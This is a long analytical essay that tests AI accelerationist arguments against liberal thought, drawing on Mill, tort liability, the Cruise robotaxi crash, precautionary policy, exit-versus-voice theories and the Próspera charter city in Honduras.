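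### What Mill allowed

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that society may use power against a person only to prevent harm to others. This rule limits the pressure of public opinion as well as the law. If someone endangers only himself, other people may argue or plead with him, but they may not compel or punish him.

Mill adds that preventing harm doesn't always justify interference. A candidate who wins a competitive examination disappoints everyone who loses, yet society steps in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. By the same reasoning, a translator who loses customers to an AI system suffers a real loss, but that loss gives her no right to have the system banned. Accelerationists can cite Mill against anyone who wants to protect jobs from automation.

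Mill offers less support to a company that wants the state to leave it alone. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he writes that "trade is a social act", because anyone who sells goods to the public affects other people's interests. He opposed government control of prices and manufacturing methods because free competition produces cheaper and better goods, not because sellers have a right to do as they like. He thought the state could undeniably act against adulterated goods and make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs. An AI company can argue that a particular safety rule would do more harm than good, but it can't claim the independence that Mill gave to private life.

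Mill found poisons a harder case because people buy them for useful purposes as well as for murder. He accepted that the state may prevent crimes as well as punish them, but he thought officials abuse prevention more easily, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier to commit. He therefore looked for precautions that would hardly trouble an honest buyer. The law may require a warning label, because any buyer would want to know that a drug is poisonous. It may also require the seller to record the date, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because that would make poison expensive for everyone and sometimes impossible to get.

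A company whose AI system can help design viruses could similarly record who uses it and for what. But Mill's register deters poisoners by making them easy to catch, so such a record would offer little protection against someone who wants to start an epidemic and does not care about being caught.

Mill also discusses a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back. If crossing is merely dangerous, the officer should warn him and let him decide, because he is risking his own life. A company that releases a dangerous technology risks other people's lives.

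### Making people pay for the harm they do

Liberals have often preferred to let people act and then make them pay for any damage. If smoke from a factory ruins the washing at the laundry next door, the laundry's owner can sue because she has property rights. Having to pay gives the factory's owner a reason to fit a filter whenever it costs less than the damage, and nobody in government needs to know anything about filters. An insurer will charge him less once he fits one, so he learns what the smoke costs without waiting for a lawsuit.

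Lawsuits work badly when many people each lose a little. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines a polluter who costs every American 20 cents. With 340 million people, the damage would be $68 million, but nobody would sue over 20 cents. Nozick suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public. Many liberals would instead accept a narrow general rule, such as a limit on chimney emissions.

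Liberals also disagree about whether a careful person should have to pay. Under the law of negligence, people pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in 1947. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss. Suppose a delivery company could spend $50,000 to remove a 1 per cent chance that a drone will do $3 million of injury. P × L is $30,000, so the company is not negligent if it takes the chance, and an injured person gets nothing.

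Richard Epstein, a legal scholar whom many libertarians follow on this subject, rejects that result. He would make the company pay because its drone hit somebody, however careful the company was. According to *Richard Epstein, strict liability, and the history of torts*, he first proposed this theory in 1973, and it still has support in the older common law. The company would probably skip the $50,000 precaution under either rule, since paying for every injury would cost it only $30,000 on average. But under Epstein's rule, the company would bear the loss instead of the injured person.

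Epstein's rule depends on a clear idea of what it means to cause an injury. In *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, Epstein answers critics who doubt that he has one. His theory is easiest to apply when a machine runs into somebody, and much harder when a chatbot explains something to a criminal, who then chooses to use it. Epstein would also let people settle risks by contract, so a customer could agree not to sue an AI company, but a bystander would not be party to that agreement.

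*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) compares the risks that people impose on each other. Two pilots who fly in the same area endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other anything for an accident that was nobody's fault. A pilot who crashes into a house should pay, because the people inside posed no such danger to him. Fletcher's test would favour strict liability for many AI accidents, since most potential victims pose no comparable danger to AI companies.

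### Risks that nobody agreed to

Epstein and Fletcher mainly ask who should pay after an accident. Nozick also asks whether anyone may impose the risk in the first place, and he finds no satisfactory answer. On a strict theory of natural rights, stealing even a penny violates a person's rights. If every small chance of violating a right also counted as a violation, nobody could drive a car. Counting only chances above some threshold would avoid this problem, but Nozick sees no principled way to set the threshold.

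He points out that a railway may endanger passers-by as much as forcing them to play Russian roulette would, if the gun had enough chambers. A society might allow the railway and forbid the game because trains are valuable. This distinction is sensible, but it relies on benefits to society, which side constraints were supposed to exclude from decisions about rights.

Nozick considers whether the state should forbid a risky activity, allow it if the person responsible pays whoever gets hurt, or allow it if that person pays everyone put at risk. Paying everyone seems fairest, but working out and delivering millions of tiny payments would cost too much. The legal scholar Charles Fried had suggested that people would agree to let each other impose ordinary risks, since everyone gains the same freedom. Nozick replied that a child who dies in an accident never got to use that freedom.

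Nozick thought the fear of assault was one reason to forbid it, rather than allow it as long as the attacker compensates the victim. If a stranger tells you he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid, even if $2,000 would fully make up for the injury.

Robert Nozick was torn about whether to forbid risky acts by people who could not afford to pay for the damage they might do. A society that forbade every uninsured risk would not be very free, he thought, but he also asked why some people should "bear the costs of others' freedom". He thought that a society that stops an epileptic from driving might owe him something, such as the cost of taxis, but that neighbours who stop a factory from using a dangerous process owe its owner nothing. An AI company barred from releasing a dangerous product seems more like the factory owner.

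Nozick used the same reasoning to defend the state. He thought a dominant protection agency could stop people from enforcing their own rights because this put others at risk, provided that it compensated the people it stopped (Fraser Institute, *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023). Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this defence fails at every step. Libertarians who agree with Warren still need a way to decide which risks people may impose on one another.

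### "A form of murder"

Andreessen calls any slowing of AI "a form of murder" because he thinks it will lead to deaths. TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death he expects AI to reduce. Fortune asks whether anyone is seriously asking to slow AI in medicine, and what he would say about the lives AI might end. The blog post *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* points out that he does not use the word "murder" for deaths caused by too little oversight.

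Murder normally means deliberate killing, which hardly describes a legislator who delays a product to save lives. Andreessen's claim also ignores the distinction, found throughout liberal law, between killing and failing to save. A person can obey a ban on killing anyone, but not a duty to save everyone who might be saved. If a child drowned near a crowded beach, such a duty could make every sunbather a criminal. English and American law therefore usually punishes a failure to rescue only when the person had a special duty, as a parent or a lifeguard does.

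Mill thought that a person can harm others by inaction as well as by action. He generally held people answerable for doing harm, but for failing to prevent it only in clear and serious cases. He would compel someone to save a life, for example, when that was obviously his duty. Andreessen's standard has no such limit. By that standard, a venture capitalist who backs a video game instead of a medical AI company also lets preventable deaths happen, though few people would call him a murderer.

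Unlike a bystander, an official who forbids a rescue interferes with it, but interfering is not always wrong. It may be right to stop a lifeguard from driving a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers to reach a drowning child, even though the child will drown. Whether it is wrong to delay an AI therefore depends on what the AI would have done to other people.

### A hypothetical delay

Suppose a company has finished a medical AI system. If the government delays its release by a year, 1,000 patients whom the system would have saved will die. If the company releases it now, a fault that would take a year to fix will cause an accident that kills 300 bystanders.

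Someone who adds up lives will oppose the delay, because it saves 300 people and loses 1,000. But if the accident would have killed 1,001 people, the same person would have to support the delay. Andreessen opposes "any deceleration", but counting lives can't justify that position without comparing the lives saved and lost in each case.

On a side-constraint view, a company may not release a product it knows will kill 300 bystanders, even to save 1,000 other people. Likewise, a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor for his organs, however many patients need them. The patients have a claim against anyone who blocks an ordinary treatment, but they have no claim to a treatment that requires other people's deaths.

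In practice the company would know only the chances. Suppose 10 million people face both dangers equally. Releasing the system gives each a 30-in-a-million chance of dying in the accident, while delaying it gives each a 100-in-a-million chance of dying from the disease. Everyone is safer if the company releases the system, so Fried's exchange of risks gives everyone a reason to accept the release. Now suppose the 300 people live beside the company's laboratory and do not need the treatment. The totals are the same, but the neighbours bear all the risk of the accident and get nothing in return.

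Under a liability view, the company could go ahead if it paid for the deaths, although no payment can compensate the dead. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, the bill would be $3 billion. At the same value per life, the system would produce $10 billion of benefit, which in principle could cover the bill. But if the company kept only Nordhaus's 2 per cent of that benefit, it would earn $200 million, so it would never release the system.

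Full liability can therefore delay a useful technology, as a regulator can. A government could prevent the delay by paying more for the treatment on the patients' behalf, whereas a cap on damages would deny the bystanders' families full compensation so that other people could be cured.

### The Cruise collision

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour.

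The next day, Cruise showed the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* says that Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road-safety regulator, although the regulator had asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave the regulator the full video that day but never corrected the report.

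On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits because the cars seemed unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Mathews (2024), in *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian*, reports that Cruise paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion and replaced nearly all its managers. Cruise also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, a $1.5 million federal penalty. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis. According to Wessling (2024), in *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*, General Motors blamed high costs, long development times and competition, so the collision was at most part of the reason.

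The settlement was several times larger than the two government penalties combined, which suggests that liability can give a company a strong reason to be careful. But liability worked here because Cruise was easy to identify and had a rich parent company. The woman could not sue the driver who hit her first unless somebody found him.

Liability also depends on knowing what happened. Like Mill's poison register, the duty to report crashes truthfully preserves evidence while leaving companies free to experiment. An accelerationist could accept such a rule without giving up much speed.

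Andreessen's argument would have been much stronger against a ban on all driverless cars. By June 2026, Cruise's rival Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The distance is also too short to draw strong conclusions about deaths, since American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles. Still, banning these cars would probably cause serious injuries that nobody would trace to the ban.

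The California DMV, however, suspended Cruise for the company's own conduct rather than banning driverless cars, and Waymo kept driving. California had required both companies to get permits, so a permit system doesn't always stop a useful technology. But Waymo drove more of its miles in Phoenix, where Arizona required much less of it, than in any other area.

### Three rules for new technology

Under the precautionary principle, the state may restrict an activity that could do serious harm before anyone proves that it will. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Activists and scientists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

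Adam Thierer, an American free-market policy analyst, defended the opposite approach in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He would let people experiment by default and deal with problems as they appear, unless somebody can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He accepts precaution only for harms that are highly probable, immediate and catastrophic or irreversible. Smith partly supports this idea of learning by experience. He points out that societies took many years to work out the rules that made factories, meat, cars and air travel safe, but he thinks those rules were a necessary part of the progress.

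Buterin set out defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in a 2023 essay. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as better air filters, faster vaccines and more secure software. The strategy depends on defensive technologies arriving first, because a laboratory that makes a dangerous virus easier to design does less damage if vaccines and filters are already in place.

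| Rule | What happens by default? | When may the state act first? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary principle | The state may restrict a possible serious harm | Before anyone proves the harm | It can overlook the harm that delay does |
| Permissionless innovation | People may experiment | When someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow | Proof may come too late |
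| Defensive acceleration | People may build most things, and protective technology gets a head start | When defences can't keep up with a danger | The same tool may help both attackers and defenders |

A liberal has no objection to Buterin spending his own money on vaccines and filters. A government that chooses which technologies count as protective faces the knowledge problem Hayek described. But even Adam Smith gave the state the task of defence, and an epidemic can threaten a country as much as an army can.

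Accelerationists use nuclear power as their main example of the harm precaution can do. Andreessen says that people invented the precautionary principle to stop nuclear power. This is doubtful, because historians usually trace it to West German air pollution laws of the 1970s. His wider point, that holding back nuclear power did harm, is much stronger. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. Countries that refused to build reactors often burned coal instead, and the pollution killed people.

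The victims of regulatory delay are hard to see. Bastiat taught economists to look for a policy's unseen effects as well as its obvious ones. When a regulator approves a drug that kills people, their families know whom to blame, but the families of people who die because she delayed a drug may never learn that it existed. She therefore has a reason to be too cautious even if she means well. Sometimes caution is right, as when Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused in the early 1960s to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

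In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen argued that existing laws already forbid most of the crimes people might commit with AI, and that the authorities should prevent those crimes or, failing that, prosecute them. He also wanted governments to use AI for defence, which is fairly close to Buterin's position. So he accepts the harm principle for people who misuse AI, but he says much less about accidents for which the developer is responsible.

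Verdon's *Notes* contain no rule about who should be liable when an experiment goes wrong. Land sees no value in the harm principle because it protects people from a process that he thinks they have no claim on.

### When no company could pay

Compensation after a harm protects people only if whoever caused it can pay. Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The average damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own average loss is only $10 million a year. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only about a hundredth of what the risk warrants on prevention. If the accident killed everyone, there would be no compensation at all, because nobody would be left to sue.

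American companies were also unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, so Congress limited their liability in 1957. The industry's insurance and shared fund now cover about $16 billion. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, the operator paid out more than 10 trillion yen, several times the American limit, and needed the Japanese government's help to do so. Nuclear power, Andreessen's favourite example of a technology that precaution held back, therefore also depended on the state to carry part of the risk. That support may have been worth it, but a consistent objection to government interference has to include interference that helps an industry grow.

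In a 2024 paper, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed repairing liability by having courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster. In the example above, if the company had one such near miss a year, a court could charge it $1 billion each time, an amount it could pay. The company would then have the right incentive before the disaster. But this works only if disasters give recognisable warnings, and some may not.

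In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, made a different proposal, in which private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify AI developers that volunteered. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. Several certifiers could try different standards, which fits Hayek's ideas. The objection from Epstein's approach is that bystanders would lose the right to sue without agreeing to it or getting anything in exchange. A compensation fund that the developers paid for could partly meet this objection.

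In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin favours liability as a first step and suggests extending it to people whose badly secured equipment an AI system takes over. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's supply of computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running.

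This is close to the worldwide control that bayeslord feared. Buterin tries to limit the danger by making one signature work for all chips or for none, so that officials could not shut down a critic and spare a friend. In that respect the scheme would resemble one of Hayek's general laws. But a few officials could still stop most of the world's AI at once, and Madison would want other officials to have both the power and a motive to make them restart it.

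## Can leaving one jurisdiction for another replace constitutional government?

Madison expected officials with separate powers to restrain one another. Nick Land and some other accelerationists think people could do without such checks if they were free to leave a badly run state for a better one. A ruler who can lose taxpayers has a reason to treat them well. But the threat of leaving does little to protect people who own a house or have relatives nearby, and it works only if somebody enforces the right to leave.

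### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a failing institution in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as when a diner stops going to a restaurant. Voice means trying to change the institution from within by complaining, protesting or voting.

Hirschman started from a puzzle in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it on long routes. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. The railway's managers could tolerate losing them because the government covered the losses. Easy exit had therefore weakened voice, Hirschman's term for complaining from within, without making the railway improve. In other cases the two work together, since managers listen more carefully to customers who might leave. Hirschman thought most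 institutions need some of both.

### States run like firms

In *The Dark Enlightenment*, an essay he published online in 2012, Land argues that democracy rewards short-term consumption. A party that may lose the next election has a reason to spend what it can on its supporters now, and voters learn to demand this spending. Each side decides it is "best to eat it all now". Land wants to protect capitalism, and he thinks this destroys the habits of saving and investment that capitalism needs.

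The economic part of the argument comes from Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who compared kings with elected politicians in a 2001 book. Suppose a country has a forest that yields $10 million of timber a year if foresters cut it slowly, or $100 million once if they cut it all down. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the yearly income is worth $200 million to someone who owns the forest for good, so he will preserve it. A politician with four years in office will see only $40 million of that income and may prefer to fell the trees. Hoppe wanted no state at all, but he thought a king who could leave the country to his heirs would do less damage than a politician.

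Land takes his alternative from Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007. Yarvin wanted to replace existing countries with thousands of small states, each owned and run for profit by a company. Shareholders would control the chief executive. Residents could leave but not vote, a design Yarvin described as all exit and no voice. In Land's version, unhappy residents can contact customer service and, if that fails, "take their custom elsewhere". The company would keep its territory safe and clean because people pay more to live in such places.

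Both men also drew on the investor Peter Thiel. In a 2009 essay for Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He doubted that voters would ever choose capitalism, partly because welfare had grown and women had gained the vote. He hoped libertarians could escape politics through the internet, space travel and settlements at sea. After readers objected, he added that he did not want to take the vote from anyone. Thiel has since said he does not think Yarvin's ideas would work.

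Elected governments can plan for the long term, although Hoppe's forest example shows a real weakness of short terms in office. Norway's governments have saved much of the country's oil income since the 1990s in a fund now worth well over a trillion dollars. Kings often borrowed for wars and failed to repay. The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the English government could borrow more cheaply after the revolution of 1688 because Parliament could now stop the king from breaking his promises. Its interest rate fell from as much as 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent in the 1730s. Other historians attribute more of the fall to better banking. If North and Weingast are even partly right, dividing power made the English government more far-sighted, the opposite of what Land would expect.

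### The network state

The entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan brought Hirschman's terms to Silicon Valley in a 2013 speech at Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. Henry Farrell's essay *No Exit Opportunities* (American Affairs, 2024) describes the speech. Srinivasan advised people with a good idea to leave their employer rather than argue with the boss. He wanted the technology industry to do the same on a larger scale by getting away from rules made in Washington. Andreessen defended the speech and later hired him.

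Srinivasan developed the idea in his 2022 book *The Network State*. An online community forms around one moral idea, even one as modest as a diet. Its members pool their money, buy land in several places and connect these settlements through the internet and cryptocurrency. If the community grows large enough, it asks existing countries to recognise it as a state. Anyone who dislikes the community can join another or found one. Verdon's *Notes* endorse network states, which fit his wish for many competing ways of organising society.

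A person can support network states without rejecting democracy, because a network state could hold elections. Andreessen praises liberal democracies in his manifesto and has said that one can read Yarvin without becoming a monarchist. Srnicek and Williams want democratic control over the planners they propose. According to American Affairs, Vitalik Buterin, who is sympathetic to network states, treats exit as a way to limit central authority rather than a substitute for it.

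### Where liberals made the same argument

Liberals have long valued exit. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that rulers had become more moderate because merchants could use bills of exchange to send their wealth abroad, where their rulers could not seize it.

The American economist Charles Tiebout gave the idea its modern form in 1956. He noticed that people can choose a town as they choose goods in a shop. A couple with children may pick one with high taxes and good schools, while a retired couple picks one with low taxes and a golf course. If there are enough towns, most people get roughly the services they want, and the councils learn what people want without holding a vote. Tiebout stated that his model assumes people can move freely, know what every town offers, and live on dividends, so nobody has to stay near a job. It also assumes that no town's policies affect its neighbours.

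In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for any single society to be best for all of them. He imagined a framework in which people could found any community they liked, including a commune or a strict religious settlement, and leave it when they chose. A community could impose rules on its members that would be unjust if a state imposed them on everyone.

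Land's complaint about democracy also has liberal ancestors. Economists of the public choice school, led by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, study politicians and voters as people who pursue their own interests. In one of Tullock's examples, farmers vote on repairs to their local roads. Suppose each of 100 farmers has a road that costs $1,000 to repair, and the repair is worth $600 to him. If 51 farmers vote to repair their own roads at everyone's expense, each of the 100 pays $510. The 51 gain $90 each, the other 49 lose $510 each, and the 100 farmers together lose $20,400.

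Buchanan and Tullock proposed stricter constitutional rules for such cases. If the vote needed a two-thirds majority, the coalition would have to repair 67 roads at a cost of $670 per farmer, and it would fall apart. Hayek also worried about majorities that buy support from one group after another. In 1979 he suggested two elected assemblies, one to make general laws and another to govern within them. In 1981, when General Pinochet ruled Chile, Hayek told a Chilean newspaper that he would prefer a liberal dictator to a democratic government without liberalism. But he was talking about a transition, and his books recommend limiting democracy rather than abolishing it.

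### What the owner of a state may do

Tiebout's towns and Nozick's communities exist inside a larger legal order. An American who stays in a badly run town can still sue it in a state or federal court. Nozick gave his framework a central authority to stop communities from attacking each other and to enforce each person's right to leave. Yarvin and Land remove that authority and let each company rule its own territory completely.

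Yarvin thinks divided power makes governments bigger because officials who share control have to buy allies with public money, which a single owner would not need to do. But the same owner would also appoint the judges and command the police, so a resident with a complaint against the owner would have to bring it to the owner's employees. The company might promise her rights in a contract, but Yarvin admits that nobody could force a sovereign company to keep its promises. He relies on its interest in protecting its reputation.

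Residents would not be equal before the law either, unless equality were profitable. A business can favour its best customers and turn away people who cost more than they spend. Yarvin saw this problem in 2008. He joked about turning unproductive residents into biodiesel, then suggested sealing them in cells with virtual reality. It is hard to tell how serious he was, but nothing in his system would forbid it. Much of the second half of Land's essay is about race, and neoreactionaries commonly defend claims about inherited racial differences that most scientists reject. A person whom several companies refuse to admit because of her race has nowhere to go, even if she is free to leave.

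Even the freedom to leave is a right against the ruler. About three million people had left East Germany by 1961, which gave the government a reason to improve the country but also a reason to build the Berlin Wall. A company that governed a country and was losing its doctors could make the same choice. Land wants people to be free to leave but doesn't say who would stop a ruler from closing the border.

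### A house with cracked foundations

Suppose a nurse owns a $200,000 house in a city that a company runs, and her mother lives ten minutes away. The company's builders dig a tunnel and crack the house's foundations, which will cost $30,000 to repair. The company denies responsibility, and a judge on its payroll rules in its favor.

She could leave, but selling the house and moving would cost $20,000, and she would want at least $50,000 to make up for living far from her mother. Leaving would not recover the $30,000 either, because any buyer would deduct the cost of the repairs from the price. She will stay unless she expects the company to do her more than $70,000 of further harm, so her right to leave does not protect her from anything less.

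Suppose a company that governs a town raises the annual charge on every house by $2,000. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, buyers will pay about $40,000 less for a house there, so a homeowner bears the loss whether she stays or sells. Richard Epstein made this point about American states in 1992. A business can move its money out of a state that treats it badly, but nobody can move land, so he wanted courts to protect landowners from their own governments.

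Competition might still help her. If the company sells 500 new plots a year at a profit of $10,000 each, and news of her case puts off 1 per cent of buyers, it will lose $50,000 and would do better to pay for the repairs. But this works only if buyers hear about the case, which requires that she, her neighbours and newspapers be free to criticise the company. The pressure would also fade once the company had sold all its land.

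A young programmer who rents a flat and works online could move easily, so the option to leave would protect him well. The nurse needs a court outside the company's control that could award her the $30,000 without making her move.

### Próspera

Honduras has tested part of this idea. The American company Honduras Próspera established a for-profit city on the island of Roatán in 2017, with low taxes and its own business rules. The *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Minicircle, a company that operated there, names Thiel, Andreessen and Srinivasan as probable investors. Próspera is not a sovereign company of Yarvin's kind. It compares itself to a municipality, and says that it cannot set up courts and that a national committee must approve its rules.

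A political attack on the Honduran Supreme Court made the zone possible. Congress approved an earlier version of such zones in 2011, with advice from the economist Paul Romer, and the court struck the law down in October 2012. According to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a report in a left-wing outlet, Congress dismissed four of the judges responsible that December and passed a similar scheme a month later. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial on the Merits* (2025), filed in the company's case against Honduras, cites a 2014 ruling in which the Supreme Court upheld the new framework. The judges who made that ruling knew that four judges had been dismissed after rejecting the earlier law.

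Residents have had little say in the city's rules. Of the seven members Minicircle lists on the council that makes them, four represent the company, two represent property owners, and one is the city's chief executive, a former lawyer for the company. Modern Diplomacy's *From Libertarian Enclaves to Global Trade Hubs* (2025), a more sympathetic account, counts nine seats. It says voting by land ownership would end by August 2025 and residents would soon dominate the council. If Minicircle's list is right, that had not happened a year later. The national committee seems to have been a weak check too, since some of its members told Bloomberg that nobody had consulted them in years.

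Minicircle, which develops gene therapies, came to Próspera to run clinical trials more cheaply than it could in the United States. It says it lost at least $1.8 million in the city's first commercial bank. The bank's founder proposed its regulations, and the council approved them. They required $10 million of capital, but Minicircle alleges that the regulator, a department of the Próspera company's local affiliate, waived this requirement without telling depositors. When the founder decided to close the bank in 2024, officials assured Minicircle that "the money is there", but it never arrived. The bank's insurance, from another affiliate, would pay about $55,000 at most.

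These are one side's allegations. Deposit insurance at an American bank would also have covered only $250,000, although the bank's regulator would not have been promoting the city to investors. If the allegations are true, being free to leave Próspera at any time did not help Minicircle, because it could not take its money. In August 2026 Minicircle sued the operator in Delaware, where the operator does not appoint the judges.

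The city's legal position was still in dispute in late 2026. Congress voted unanimously in April 2022 to repeal the zone law. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but Deloitte's *Legal Alert* (2024) explains that the amendment needed a second vote, which Congress never held. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the legal framework had been unconstitutional from the start. Próspera ZEDE, the zone's administration, replies that five justices dissented, that a retroactive ruling is void, and that a trade treaty guarantees its framework for 50 years. *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) describes the zones as "legally void".

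Próspera still operates, and in September 2026 it appointed its own civil prosecutor. Lopez (2026) reports in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal* that the Honduran state's chief lawyer thought the appointment unlawful and was considering legal action. Days later the state filed a complaint against two people linked to the city, and Próspera asked for talks.

The company is also claiming about $10.8 billion from Honduras, more than a quarter of the country's annual output. The previous government withdrew from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for such disputes, in 2024. President Nasry Asfura reversed this in March 2026, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). Later that month the tribunal refused to decide Honduras's objections separately, before the rest of the case, remarking that "justice delayed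 is justice denied" (ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026)). It has not yet ruled on the claim.

A liberal can sympathise with both sides. Investors have reason to object when a court declares that the law they invested under never existed. In October 2024 armed police closed an office building without notice or due process, according to Próspera's *Hostility Toward Investors Threatens Roatán's Business Future* (2024). But Honduran taxpayers, most of whom had no part in the agreement, would have to pay the damages. They include families in Crawfish Rock, the village beside the zone. One resident interviewed in Criterio.hn's *ZEDE Próspera* has lived there for 35 years.

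When the government turned against it, the company stayed because it could not move its buildings on Roatán, and it asked independent judges to make the government keep a promise. A homeowner in the city cannot move her house either, and anyone considering buying it can read Próspera's own warning of possible expropriation and property disputes (Próspera, 2025).

### Faction

Farrell thinks Silicon Valley has neglected the classical liberals who worried most about faction, meaning a group that pursues its own interest or passion against the rights of others. He cites David Hume and *The Federalist*. Madison argued in 1787 that free people will always form factions because they differ in their property, opinions and loyalties. He wanted a large republic with so many factions that none could easily dominate. By that reasoning, a small community built around one moral idea is especially dangerous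 to dissenters, because nearly everyone else is on the same side. Srinivasan could answer that dissenters can leave a small community more easily than a large republic, though owning a house there would make leaving harder.

Farrell concludes that when you try to escape disagreement, you "bring the disagreements along with you". He wants technology entrepreneurs to accept what he calls an open society, in which opponents put up with one another and make some use of their disagreements. In American Affairs, he says he thinks this requires a state strong enough to keep order and constrained enough not to abuse its strength. Elections must also change governments peacefully, partly because losing parties have a reason to develop better policies. He borrows much of this from North and Weingast and from the philosopher Ernest Gellner, who thought that people can join and leave associations freely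 only where such a balance already exists.

Farrell's main example is Ross Ulbricht, who founded the online drug market Silk Road and believed that competition would keep such markets honest without a state. When a user threatened to publish customers' names and addresses, Ulbricht tried to hire a killer, though probably nobody died. The story fits Farrell's argument but is weak evidence about lawful communities, because Ulbricht could not call the police about a threat to his criminal business, whereas a company town in Nozick's framework could. Próspera supports Farrell better, because its founders went to Honduras for lighter rules and soon had to deal with Honduran courts, voters and neighbours.

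### Has voice failed?

Supporters of exit can reply that voters have had decades to stop harmful regulation and have mostly failed. One vote almost never decides an election, so few people study the issues before they vote, while someone who chooses where to live gets what she chooses and has a good reason to study her options. The reply fits California housing well. The state's cities made it so hard to build that homes there became some of the most expensive in the country. About 102,000 people moved from California to Texas in 2022, and about 42,000 moved the other way. In 2025 California exempted most new housing in its cities from environmental reviews that had delayed it for years. The departures probably helped bring about the change, though legislators also faced loud campaigns from residents who had stayed.

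Competition between jurisdictions restrains rulers less when the harm crosses a border. A small state that lets laboratories handle dangerous viruses without supervision may attract companies and tax revenue, while most of the people at risk live elsewhere. Tiebout's model assumes that one community's policies don't affect others in this way. People in neighbouring states can't escape an epidemic by moving, so those states would need treaties, which depend on governments that can bind themselves.

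Exit matters most to people who have no voice where they live. Roughly six million Black Americans left the South between about 1910 and 1970, when most who stayed could not vote. Many found better wages and schools in the North, and no reform of southern politics would have helped them as soon. Southern employers noticed the loss of workers, and some towns arrested labor recruiters. But half a century of migration did not end segregation. Most Black southerners could vote only after Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 and federal officials, whom the southern states did not control, began to enforce it.

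## What have accelerationists supported once they had political influence?

Some accelerationists who admired the idea of exit from the political system now try to influence it. Marc Andreessen defended Srinivasan's speech about escaping rules made in Washington, and he now spends tens of millions of dollars to influence who makes those rules. He has opposed most new restrictions on AI, which is consistent with his manifesto. But his political network also wants the federal government to override the states on AI, and he helped elect a president who raised tariffs and had the government take a stake in a chip company.

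The political record of accelerationists is mostly that of Andreessen and his firm, a16z. Andreessen says in his manifesto that he believes in accelerationism, and the movement's writers, Land and Verdon, are not political donors on his scale. Many people on Andreessen's side share only a policy or a party with him. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helps fund the same political network. Elon Musk also backed Donald Trump in 2024, but in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months.

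### What technology founders believed in 2017

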